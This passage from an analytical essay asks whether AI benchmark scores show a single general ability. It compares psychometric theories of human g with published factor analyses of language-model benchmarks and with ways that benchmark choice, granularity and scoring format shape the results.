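Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model restates Spearman's theory. Thomson assumes that any element can contribute to any test, so each element is already a small piece of general ability, and the fraction of elements that a test uses amounts to its general-factor loading. This objection is right about the mathematics. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, and *Measuring mental capacity* describes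 the modern version as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply very different pictures of how the brain works. In practice, researchers would have one thing to find or improve under Spearman's model and thousands under Thomson's.

Van der Maas and colleagues list three other objections, based on data from people, that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised. Some very narrow tests have high general-factor loadings, though a narrow test should use few elements. Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate highly, while closely related ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas losing widely used elements should impair performance on many tests. These objections weaken random sampling as a theory of the human brain, but they provide little evidence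 about language models, which may be organised differently.

### Shared processes and mutual help

In process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, the sampling is less random. Each test draws on specialised processes, such as those for language or spatial reasoning, and on executive processes, such as controlling attention. All tests use many of the same executive processes and therefore correlate, and those that also share specialised processes correlate more. Suppose every test uses four of five executive processes plus four specialised ones, all independent and equally important. Two tests from different domains then share an average of 3.2 executive processes out of the eight processes each uses, and correlate at about 0.4. For language models, the executive processes might correspond to skills like keeping track of a long prompt or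 giving an answer in the required format.

Mutualism explains the correlations by development. van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake in which species help one another to flourish. Each cognitive process $x_i$ grows towards a limit that depends on its own resources $K_i$, and gets a boost from every other process:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+\frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}x_j$$

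Here $a_i$ sets the speed of growth and $M_{ij}$ is how strongly process $j$ helps process $i$. In their main simulation, 1,000 imaginary people each had 16 processes, with resources drawn independently and every $M_{ij}$ set to 0.05. The final levels of the processes correlated at about 0.5, and a single-factor model fitted them well. Without the mutual help, the correlations were close to zero.

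The algebra shows where the correlations come from. Growth stops when $x_i = K_i + 0.05\sum_{j\neq i}x_j$. Solving the 16 equations together gives

$$x_i=\frac{K_i+0.2\sum_j K_j}{1.05}$$

Every process therefore ends up depending on the sum of all the resources. If each $K$ has a variance of 1, the numerators for any two processes each have a variance of 2.04 and their covariance is 1.04, so the processes correlate at 0.51. The first component accounts for 54% of the total variance.

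Another simulation included no mutual help but gave people resources that correlated at 0.5, as a general ability might cause. The results looked almost the same. Mutualism with equal strengths is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings. The positive manifold also remained when the strengths varied so much that about a fifth of them were negative, meaning that some processes hindered others.

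Mutualism does make a separate prediction about development. In the simulations, early scores barely predict final ones, but scores become more predictive as the processes interact. This resembles a classic finding that test performance in the first three years of life has almost no correlation with performance at 18. But infant tests also measure different things from adult tests, so the finding isn't conclusive evidence for mutualism.

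### Do different batteries find the same factor?

If a general factor came mainly from the choice of tests, different batteries should give different factors. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) checked this with 436 adults from a study of twins reared apart, including some spouses and other relatives. The participants took three batteries of 14, 17 and 11 tests. One emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised non-verbal reasoning and visual patterns, and the third was the Wechsler intelligence scale. For each battery, the researchers grouped the tests into three or five correlated factors and extracted a general factor from those. The three general factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

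This result could easily have been different. In the earlier example with reasoning and recall benchmarks, a battery of only reasoning tests and a battery of only recall tests would have factors that correlated at 0.375. The human batteries were broad enough to avoid this. Narrower abilities, such as memory span and processing speed, also recurred across the batteries, and the authors warn against treating these as noise.

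*Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries that had many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. The general factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with one battery of four very similar reasoning tasks, where the lowest correlation was 0.77.

Both studies are strong evidence that broad human batteries measure the same thing, but much weaker evidence that it is a single ability. In Thomson's model, tests in two different batteries draw on the same pool of elements, so they correlate as highly as tests within one battery, and the two general factors correlate perfectly. The near-perfect correlations are also between inferred factors, which exclude each test's peculiarities. Ordinary averages correlate less closely: if every test uses 70% of the elements, people's averages on twelve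 tests correlate at 0.97 with their averages on twelve others.

### Small and narrow batteries

AI analyses often use far fewer tests than the batteries above. In *The dependability of general-factor loadings*, Floyd, Shands and colleagues (2009) used test data from 1,409 American adults aged 20 to 39 to study the effect of battery size. They drew random batteries of eight, four and two tests from a pool of 39, then added seven "probe" tests to each battery, one at a time, to see how much the probes' loadings changed from battery to battery.

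The loadings could change a lot, even with the same people and the same probe test. In factor analyses of eight-test batteries, a probe test of quickly matching visual symbols had a loading of 0.70 in a battery with several speeded tests, but 0.45 in one dominated by knowledge and language. In the two-test batteries, loadings ranged from 0.43 to 0.81.

Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, repeated the exercise on 433 people from the twin study. He also directly compared each small battery's first principal component with the general factor from a hierarchical model of all 42 tests, whereas Floyd and colleagues had only estimated this agreement with a formula. The table gives the average correlations for batteries that did not overlap. Its last column converts Major's figures into the proportion of pairs of people whom the two measures would rank in opposite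 order, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Tests per battery, plus one probe | Floyd and colleagues, estimated | Major, measured | Pairs ranked in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 20% |

The two studies drew different conclusions from similar numbers. Floyd and colleagues called the loadings highly dependable after excluding those from PCA, which were inflated. Their dependability coefficient, which is similar to a reliability, ranged from 0.72 to 0.99. But the 0.99 is for loadings averaged over 30 overlapping batteries, three battery sizes and two methods. In the same analysis, differences between the probe tests accounted for only 71% of the variance in individual loadings. Major found that the coefficient depends heavily on the choice of probes. In one of his analyses, removing an unusual probe, a test of visual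 memory, lowered it from 0.93 to 0.82. Major, whose study was published as Major, Johnson and Bouchard (2011), concluded that small batteries without a hierarchical model are too inaccurate for theoretical research.

For AI, the main concern is narrowness. The formula that Floyd and colleagues used is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)}$$

where $n$ is the number of tests and $\lambda$ the first eigenvalue. It worked well in Major's check because he chose tests at random from a diverse pool. Four near-copies of one test, correlating at 0.95, would have an eigenvalue of 3.85 and an estimated agreement of 0.99, even if they measured one narrow skill. The five-benchmark battery in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* has an eigenvalue of 4.50 and would also get 0.99. Nobody drew those benchmarks at random from everything that a model might do, so the figure says little about whether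 a different set would give the same factor.

Even with a broad battery, what the general factor seems to measure can depend on whether an analyst looks at individual tests or broad abilities. *More than just 1 g* cites a study of two human batteries in which tests of acquired knowledge had the highest loadings among individual tests, while fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) had the highest loading among broad abilities. An analyst could therefore describe the same general factor as mostly knowledge based on the test loadings, or mostly reasoning based on the ability loadings.

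### What a narrower range of people does

Range restriction shrinks the general factor among people, as it does among AI models. Floyd and colleagues chose a nationally representative sample partly to avoid this.

A general factor can explain less variance in one sample than in another and still be the same factor. The Dutch seamen in *Still just 1 g* were very similar in age and had a somewhat restricted range of ability, yet the general factors from their broader test batteries agreed almost perfectly. Range restriction therefore matters more for claims about how much variance the general factor explains than for claims that two batteries have the same general factor.

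A wide range of ages can inflate the correlations between test scores, as pooling generations of models does. Johnson and colleagues, whose participants were 18 to 79 years old, adjusted every score for age and sex before looking for a general factor. The corresponding step in an AI analysis that pools models released over several years is to adjust for release date.

### Deep and contingent worlds

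One explanation for a general factor in AI scores has no close human parallel, because it depends on companies deciding what their models should be good at. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an undated essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, sets out this explanation by contrasting two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each improved by unrelated work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

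Suppose three developers have budgets of 10, 20 and 30 units. In the deep world, each unit improves the one ability enough to add a point to every benchmark, so the developers' models score 10, 20 and 30 on all of them. In the contingent world, each developer divides its budget equally among ten skills, and each unit spent on a skill adds ten points to that skill's benchmark. The models again score 10, 20 and 30 on every benchmark. The benchmarks correlate perfectly in both worlds, and we could tell the worlds apart only if a developer changed how it divided its budget. If the second developer moved half of its mathematics budget to coding, its model would score 10 in mathematics and 30 in coding in the contingent world.

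Epoch AI finds a hint of such uneven spending in its own data. A weak second component separates Anthropic's Claude models, which are good at agentic tasks but less exceptional at advanced mathematics, from competitors' models. The essay treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, and I agree that it is slight, because human test batteries also show narrower abilities alongside a strong general factor. Developers' heavy investment in specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though the essay notes that they could be buying such data even if the training generalises very well.

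Past AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. The essay suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have trained on, and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. According to the essay, benchmarks also probably attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tests.

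### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Developers build each new model to improve on earlier ones, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out, so a score matrix tracks engineering progress over time. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies optimise them for known benchmarks. People get coaching and practise for exams too, but they are not designed in response to earlier generations' intelligence test scores.

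If AI researchers repeated the study by Johnson and colleagues with three broad sets of benchmarks and found near-perfect correlations between the general factors, the result would fit both the contingent world and the deep one, because companies with larger budgets could have paid for improvements in all three sets. The result would be more informative if one set covered tasks on which no developer had tried to improve its models.

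Johnson and colleagues discuss a suggestion that intelligence tests mostly measure skills that people have had roughly equal chances to learn, which would make it easier to attribute differences in scores to differences in the ability to learn. But two language models may have seen very different amounts of material relevant to a benchmark, so the same score can reflect good general learning in one and heavy practice in the other.

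On the other hand, developers can improve one skill directly and see whether others improve too, as in the earlier example of mathematics and coding. The table compares four cases in which any two skills correlate at about 0.5, and shows what happens to coding in each case when a developer improves a model's mathematics.

| Explanation | What the developer improves | Gain in coding as a share of the gain in mathematics |
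|---|---|---|
| Single ability, equal effect on both skills | The ability itself | 100% |
| Thomson's model, each test using half the elements | All the elements that the mathematics test uses | 50% |
| Mutualism, with the 16 processes simulated above | The resources for mathematics, before development | 17% |
| Contingent world | Mathematics alone | 0% |

Some transfer from mathematics to coding would therefore count against a purely contingent world, but it would not by itself establish a single ability.

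## How published factor analyses differ

Researchers who have applied these methods to real benchmark scores report from one to eight factors. The seven analyses compared here differ in their models, tasks, methods, rules and aims.

Four of the published analyses date from 2023 and 2024, and most of the models they cover, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, are now obsolete. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) examines how many abilities language models have. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) tests whether models have a general factor like the one in people. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) looks for a few summary scores that predict performance on harder tasks. *Danoliteracy of Generative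 Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) introduces a benchmark for Danish and checks whether scores on its eight tasks correlate.

The other three are more recent. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, looked for a set of skills to replace the average score. Epoch AI examined the data behind its capability index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes a factor analysis of standard benchmarks as background for a new benchmark.

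| Analysis | Models | Tasks | Method | Rule for the number of factors | Factors found | First-factor share | Kind of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, oblique rotation | Hull method, with a Bayesian check | 3, correlated | 33% | Total variance, after rotation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | Prior hypothesis of general and narrower factors | 1 general, 1 narrower | About 66% | Unclear |
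| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | PCA | Cumulative variance | 3 components | Nearly 80% | Total variance |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | PCA and factor analysis | Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis | 1 | 75%, or 93–95% | Total variance, or common variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis, varimax rotation | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 | None given | – |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Those from 2023 or later | PCA | Parallel analysis | 1, and a borderline second | About 50% | Total variance |
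| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% | Total variance |

### Three factors from 29 models

Burnell and colleagues used scores from HELM, a public suite of language tasks. They began with 34 tasks and removed those with too many missing scores, those with no clear cognitive basis, and one of two near-identical question-answering tasks. That left 27 tasks and 29 models. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, though a few were negative. For example, scores on judging the sentiment of film reviews correlated at −0.25 with scores on law school admission questions.

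The Hull method, which stops adding factors when another would improve the fit too little to justify the added complexity, gave three factors here. Article summarisation and passage-based questions loaded on a comprehension factor. Predicting the next word of ordinary English text loaded on a language-modelling factor, and mathematics and pattern puzzles loaded on a reasoning factor.

The model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, estimates the number of factors from the data and assigns each task to at most one factor. The second analysis also produced three factors, with mostly the same tasks in each.

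However, both methods used the same 29 models, and three of those models had a large influence on the factors. On the reasoning factor, two large InstructGPT models from OpenAI scored 3.58 and 3.11, while no other model scored above 1.04. Squaring and adding the published scores shows that these two models account for 78% of the factor's variance. On the language-modelling factor, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 and accounts for 56% of the variance. Without these three models, two of the three factors might look quite different.

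Differences in training may explain part of this pattern. Eight of the 29 models were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. Burnell and colleagues suggest that it shifts a model from predicting ordinary text towards completing the user's task.

The three factors are also compatible with a higher-level general factor. Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning and language modelling correlate at 0.22. A general factor reproduces all three correlations if its loadings are 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. It would then be almost identical to comprehension, the factor to which the Bayesian analysis assigned 13 of the 27 tasks. The correlations are imprecise, however, and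 the 95% confidence interval for the lowest, 0.22, runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

### A general factor from 591 models

Ilić and Gignac had about twenty times as many models. With 29 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.56 runs from 0.24 to 0.77. With 591 it runs from 0.50 to 0.61. (The second interval is too narrow if many of the models are variants of one another.)

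One study used 12 tests chosen to match four broad abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. As the researchers expected, the scores correlated positively (a "positive manifold") and yielded a general factor. The researchers had also allowed for narrower factors and found one, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. Models with more parameters (the numbers set during training) scored higher on both factors, though the gains shrank as models grew.

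This result is closer to Burnell and colleagues' than the number of factors suggests. Their comprehension factor also combined knowledge with reading, since recalling facts from Wikipedia loaded on it at 0.82. They describe correlated factors, while this study describes a general factor plus a narrower one, but both allow for shared variance and more specific variance.

The figure of about 66% for the general factor is hard to compare with the others because its denominator is unclear. If it is a share of total variance, two typical tests would correlate at roughly 0.65, but if it is a share of common variance, the correlations could be much weaker.

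Ilić and Gignac suggest that the factor may reflect how efficiently a model processes information and solves problems. But they do not determine whether language models show intelligence or achievement, meaning skills and knowledge acquired through training. A larger sample doesn't help answer that question, because a model trained on more material could score higher on all 12 tests in either case.

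### A first component from an incomplete table

Epoch AI's index combines 39 benchmarks, but most models have scores on only some of them. PCA needs a complete table, so Epoch AI prepared the data in several steps:

1. It kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later, and models with at least eight scores.
2. It merged the different reasoning settings of each model and kept the highest score.
3. It converted scores between 0 and 1 to logits, the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that an improvement from 90% to 99% counts slightly more than one from 50% to 90%.
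4. It filled each gap using the five models with the most similar scores, giving the closest ones the most weight.

Leaving out older benchmarks removes many on which recent models all score near the maximum. Requiring eight scores favours well-known models, because testers run them on many benchmarks. If those models are more alike in general strength than the full set, the first component will be smaller.

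Filling in missing scores could instead enlarge the first component. If a model has no score on a coding benchmark, it is given the average score of its five nearest neighbours. Those models are probably about as strong as it is overall, so their average will follow the general ranking more closely than a real test result might. Epoch AI doesn't report how many scores it filled in, whereas Ruan and colleagues had gaps in less than 1% of their data.

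The first component explains about half of the total variance, and all its weights are positive. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has the largest weight, at 0.30. Twelve benchmarks account for 80% of the squared weight, so no single benchmark dominates.

The second component has positive weights on benchmarks of office work and computer use, and on one based on the factory-building game Factorio. It has negative weights on two visual benchmarks and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The lowest five include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component separates the two companies' models by their relative strengths rather than their overall capability.

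In a parallel analysis, this second component was only borderline significant, and the remaining ones were consistent with noise. Even that may overstate the second component's significance, because the analysis compares the scores with random tables whose rows are independent, and successive Claude models are not. Filling in missing scores from the nearest neighbours could add to the problem if a Claude model's neighbours are mostly other Claude models.

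### What the table cannot settle

Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* reports one. Burnell and colleagues used older models, a wider mix of language tasks, an oblique rotation and the Hull method. The later study used newer models, harder benchmarks, a single unrotated factor and parallel analysis. Any of these differences, alone or combined, could explain the disagreement.

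The first component's share of total variance allows a fairer comparison, because its minimum can be calculated from the average correlation. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, the average correlation across 27 tasks is 0.56, so the first component must account for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance. The ten loadings in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* range from 0.77 to 0.94 and imply an average correlation of about 0.75, so the first component's share is at least 77%. The other three analyses in the next table report the share itself, and the same formula then gives the highest possible average correlation.

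| Analysis | First component's share of total variance | Average correlation | Factors or components reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Nearly 80% | At most 0.77 | 3 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | At least 77% | About 0.75 | 1 |
| Holm and colleagues | 75% | At most 0.71 | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | At least 58% | 0.56 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | About 50% | At most about 0.5 | 1, and a borderline second |

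A larger first component does not mean that a study will report fewer factors. Epoch AI concludes that a single dimension dominates. Burnell and colleagues conclude that language models' capabilities are not monolithic, even though the first component is larger in their data than in Epoch AI's. An unrotated PCA of Burnell and colleagues' scores would also have shown a dominant component.

Ruan and colleagues interpret three components as general capability, reasoning and programming. Together these explain about 97% of the variance. Reasoning and programming explain roughly 17% between them, so programming, the smaller of the two, explains at most about 9%. Kaiser's rule would have discarded it, because with eight benchmarks a component must explain at least 12.5% to be kept. But Ruan and colleagues wanted components that help with prediction, and a small component can do that.

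Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. No first component in the table above reaches 85%, so this requirement would have produced more than one factor in all five analyses. It also lets in weak factors. One of their eight factors, which they call social and ethical judgment, has no loading above 0.38, and a loading of 0.38 corresponds to only 14% of a task's variance.

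### Comparisons that hold something constant

A few comparisons, some within a single study, change fewer things at once. Maimon and colleagues ran both factor analysis and PCA on the same 60 models and 44 tasks. The strongest dimension was similar under both methods, but the others matched much less closely. On a similarity measure where 1 means an identical pattern of loadings, the matches ranged from 0.29 to 0.93.

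They prefer factor analysis to PCA partly because its scores agree better with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, compared with 0.28 for the equivalent PCA score. But a plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at 0.86. Averaging the eight factors gives a weak factor as much influence as a strong one, which may be why the factor average did worse than the plain average.

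The share of variance a factor explains depends on the denominator, even when the data stay the same. In Holm and colleagues' analysis of eight tasks, the first factor has an eigenvalue of 5.9 and the second 0.3. The first factor therefore explains 74% of the total variance (5.9 out of 8), close to the 75% from PCA. Their abstract reports 95%, which is 5.9 divided by the sum of the two eigenvalues.

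They also applied one method to several leaderboards, including ScandEval, which tests models in Scandinavian and other languages. With 199 models in each analysis, the first factor accounted for 88% of common variance on the eight Danish tasks and 77% on the full set of 24. Kaiser's rule kept one factor for the Danish tasks and two for the full set, while parallel analysis kept two for both. The broader set of tasks weakened the first factor somewhat, but it was still much larger than the second, which accounted for 16%.

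The studies by Burnell and by Maimon share at least 16 tasks, but those tasks group very differently. In Burnell's study, BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.97 with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and both loaded on reasoning. In Maimon's, BBQ loads mainly on a factor for entailment and bias, while GSM8K loads at 0.39 on a factor for precision, on which BBQ loads at −0.29. The 0.97 correlation probably arose largely because two InstructGPT models scored far above the rest. The studies also differ in rotation and number of factors, so *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which keeps the benchmarks fixed while the models change, makes a cleaner comparison.

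Maimon and colleagues tested how much their factors change when the set of models changes. When they removed a random 30% of the models, the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. This is a mild test, because a random selection leaves the mix of models much the same. They also fitted the factors to 48 older models and used those factors to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The errors were three to four times as large as for the older models. Some increase was inevitable because the loadings were fitted to the older models, but the newer ones may also have had different score profiles. Maimon and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as movement within the existing set of skills.

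*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* implies that the first component explains at least 77% of the variance, close to Zhu's 79.4%, so the two analyses agree when both percentages use the same denominator. But they share a leaderboard and probably many of the same models, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the result would hold elsewhere.

Ruan et al. and Holm et al. each ran PCA on about 80 models and eight tasks, and their first components accounted for nearly 80% and 75% of total variance, respectively. Ruan et al. used mostly English tasks in knowledge, mathematics and coding, while Holm et al. included the Danish citizenship test and Danish news summaries. Ruan et al. first analyzed only base models, which have had no instruction tuning, but got similar results when they repeated the analysis on instruction-tuned models.

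Either a single ability or the wide range of model sizes in both studies could explain why such different tasks give similar shares. Within each model family that Ruan and colleagues examined, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute ($R^2$ above 0.9). In the Danish study, overall scores had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with parameter count among 38 open models.

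Similar shares also don't show that the two batteries measure the same thing. Holm and colleagues compared their overall Danish scores with two English leaderboards and found correlations of only about 0.5, far below the near-perfect agreement between general factors from broad human test batteries. Part of that gap is expected, because the human figures compare inferred factors, not overall scores. The Danish comparison also used only 12 models for one leaderboard and 15 for the other, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (−0.2 to 0.8 and 0 to 0.8).

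## What happens when the tasks change and the models stay fixed

Keeping the same set of models and changing only the benchmarks can isolate the effect of the tasks, which comparing published analyses can't do. Several studies have done something close to this by dropping benchmarks, comparing them by subject, or breaking them into single questions.

### Refitting one scale on fewer benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, although only about a fifth of the possible scores exist. Their method, which underlies Epoch AI's capability index, assumes that

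$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have taken different ones. Suppose $\alpha_b$ is 1 for every benchmark, and model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. A's ability is then one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are two units apart. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on the easy one, but this holds only if the same ability determines scores on both.

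Ho and colleagues refitted the scale on 100 random subsets of the benchmarks to test how much the choice of benchmarks matters. With all 38 benchmarks, the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Across the subsets, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The paper doesn't report how much individual models' rankings changed.

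This is good evidence that the measured rate of progress doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about the factor. All the subsets come from the same pool, so a kind of task missing from the pool is missing from every subset. The formula also gives each model a single capability, so refitting it can't reveal a second one.

Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks that AI companies optimise for with benchmarks that they don't. They counted a benchmark as optimised-for if at least one of eight large developers had published a score on it. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for set, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the same benchmarks often produced differences as large (the p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37).

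The comparison concerns average capability. Two sets of benchmarks can give the same average and still rank the models differently, and a developer can train for a benchmark without publishing a score. The result therefore doesn't rule out that commercial attention makes popular benchmarks correlate.

### Do tests of the same ability agree more?

If benchmarks measured distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models from 31 families. They ran all the models themselves on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and labeled each benchmark by what its creators said it measured. They then dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four whose rankings seemed to depend on output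 format, leaving 48.

After the researchers excluded summarisation, which did differ from the rest, pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label had the same average rank correlation, to two decimal places, as pairs with different labels. They repeated the comparison separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. The differences between the two averages were −0.01 and 0.00, so old, weak models don't explain the result.

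The same pattern appears in answers to individual questions. Desai and colleagues predicted whether a model would get a question right, using either one ability shared by two benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Their measure of accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Using separate abilities raised it by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark.

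Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a somewhat larger role for subject matter, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. But each correlation uses only the models tested on both benchmarks, sometimes as few as five, so the range of models differs from pair to pair. Desai and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because nearly the same models were given every test.

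A single general ability would explain why the labels don't matter, but so would a common cause such as model size. The open models alone range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and these size differences could easily hide any difference between reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the dominant dimension before comparing labels.

Safety benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests correlate at −0.42 on average with those that test whether it avoids refusing harmless ones, so a battery with both kinds has no positive manifold (the pattern in which all tests correlate positively). Refusals are hard to keep out of a capability battery, even if one argues that they reflect willingness and should be excluded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the scoring counted every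 refusal as a wrong answer.

The way a benchmark is scored can affect its correlation with other benchmarks more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the pair shared a subject label and whether it shared a scoring format (multiple choice, exact match, or grading by another language model). The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a label. These estimates should be treated with some caution because the benchmarks graded by a language model are all about safety, so format and subject overlap. One refusal benchmark does separate the two, and its multiple-choice version groups with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-response refusal tests.

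The study also supports Burnell and colleagues' finding that the social-bias test BBQ groups with reasoning tests. Among these 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks. Many BBQ questions describe an ambiguous situation in which the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get them wrong because of poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

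### Questions, categories and whole benchmarks

An analyst can also change the tasks without adding or removing any, by choosing whether a column of the score matrix holds a whole benchmark, a category within it or a single question. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, study this choice with a measure called effective dimensionality:

$$\text{ED}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

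where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components. If one component has all the variance, ED is 1, and if four components share it equally, ED is 4. The invented table of four benchmarks, with variances of 3.15, 0.56, 0.22 and 0.07, has an ED of 1.6.

Sha and Zhao write that using category or benchmark scores inflates apparent dimensionality by up to five times. The figure comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software tools correctly. The second component held 26% of the variance when they analysed the leaderboard's scores by category, but 5% when they analysed single questions. This is probably because a category table gives each of the 20 categories its own column, however few questions it has, so a few unusual categories can form a sizeable component.

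By contrast, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, has an ED of 1.1 across its 14 subjects and 6.8 across its individual questions.

Averaging can produce this second pattern even when there is only one ability. Suppose a test has 14 subjects with 100 questions each, and any two questions correlate at 0.1. The first component of the 1,400 questions holds (1 + 1,399 × 0.1)/1,400, or 10% of the variance. Averaging removes most of the noise in single answers, so two subject scores correlate at

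$$\frac{100\times0.1}{1+99\times0.1}=0.92$$

and the first component of the 14 subjects holds 92%. With an unlimited number of models, ED would fall from about 93 to 1.2, although the same single ability produced every score.

Neither single questions nor whole-benchmark averages give the true number of dimensions, because noise in single questions can look like extra dimensions and an average can hide a real skill that only a few questions need. Sha and Zhao therefore treat ED as an upper bound. BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming, has an ED of 29, the second highest of the 22 benchmarks in their main comparison, behind its own instruction-based variant. Only eight of its components exceed what shuffled data produce, and at most two reappear reliably when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves.

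The same caution applies to their figures for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The ED is 1.7 for its six benchmark scores across 4,576 models and 4.5 for its 43 subtasks across only 188 models, so both the tasks and the models changed.

### How a benchmark gets into a battery

Random subsets and finer columns still come from benchmarks that somebody chose to include. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It excludes benchmarks that report ratings from head-to-head contests, because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1. According to Ho and colleagues, the benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself must also be easy to run. Desai and colleagues excluded tasks that needed human graders or several turns of conversation.

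Analysts need scores from enough models on each benchmark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* required more than 100 models per benchmark. Zhu excluded the only benchmark with images from the main analysis because requiring scores on it would have cut the complete table from 96 model configurations to at most 66. The five-benchmark core battery in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* omits MMLU-Pro, whose correlation with the coding test HumanEval was only 0.04.

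The last column of this table is a prediction from the algebra of correlations, since nobody has measured each filter's effect separately.

| Filter | Tasks that tend to be missing | Likely effect on the first factor |
|---|---|---|
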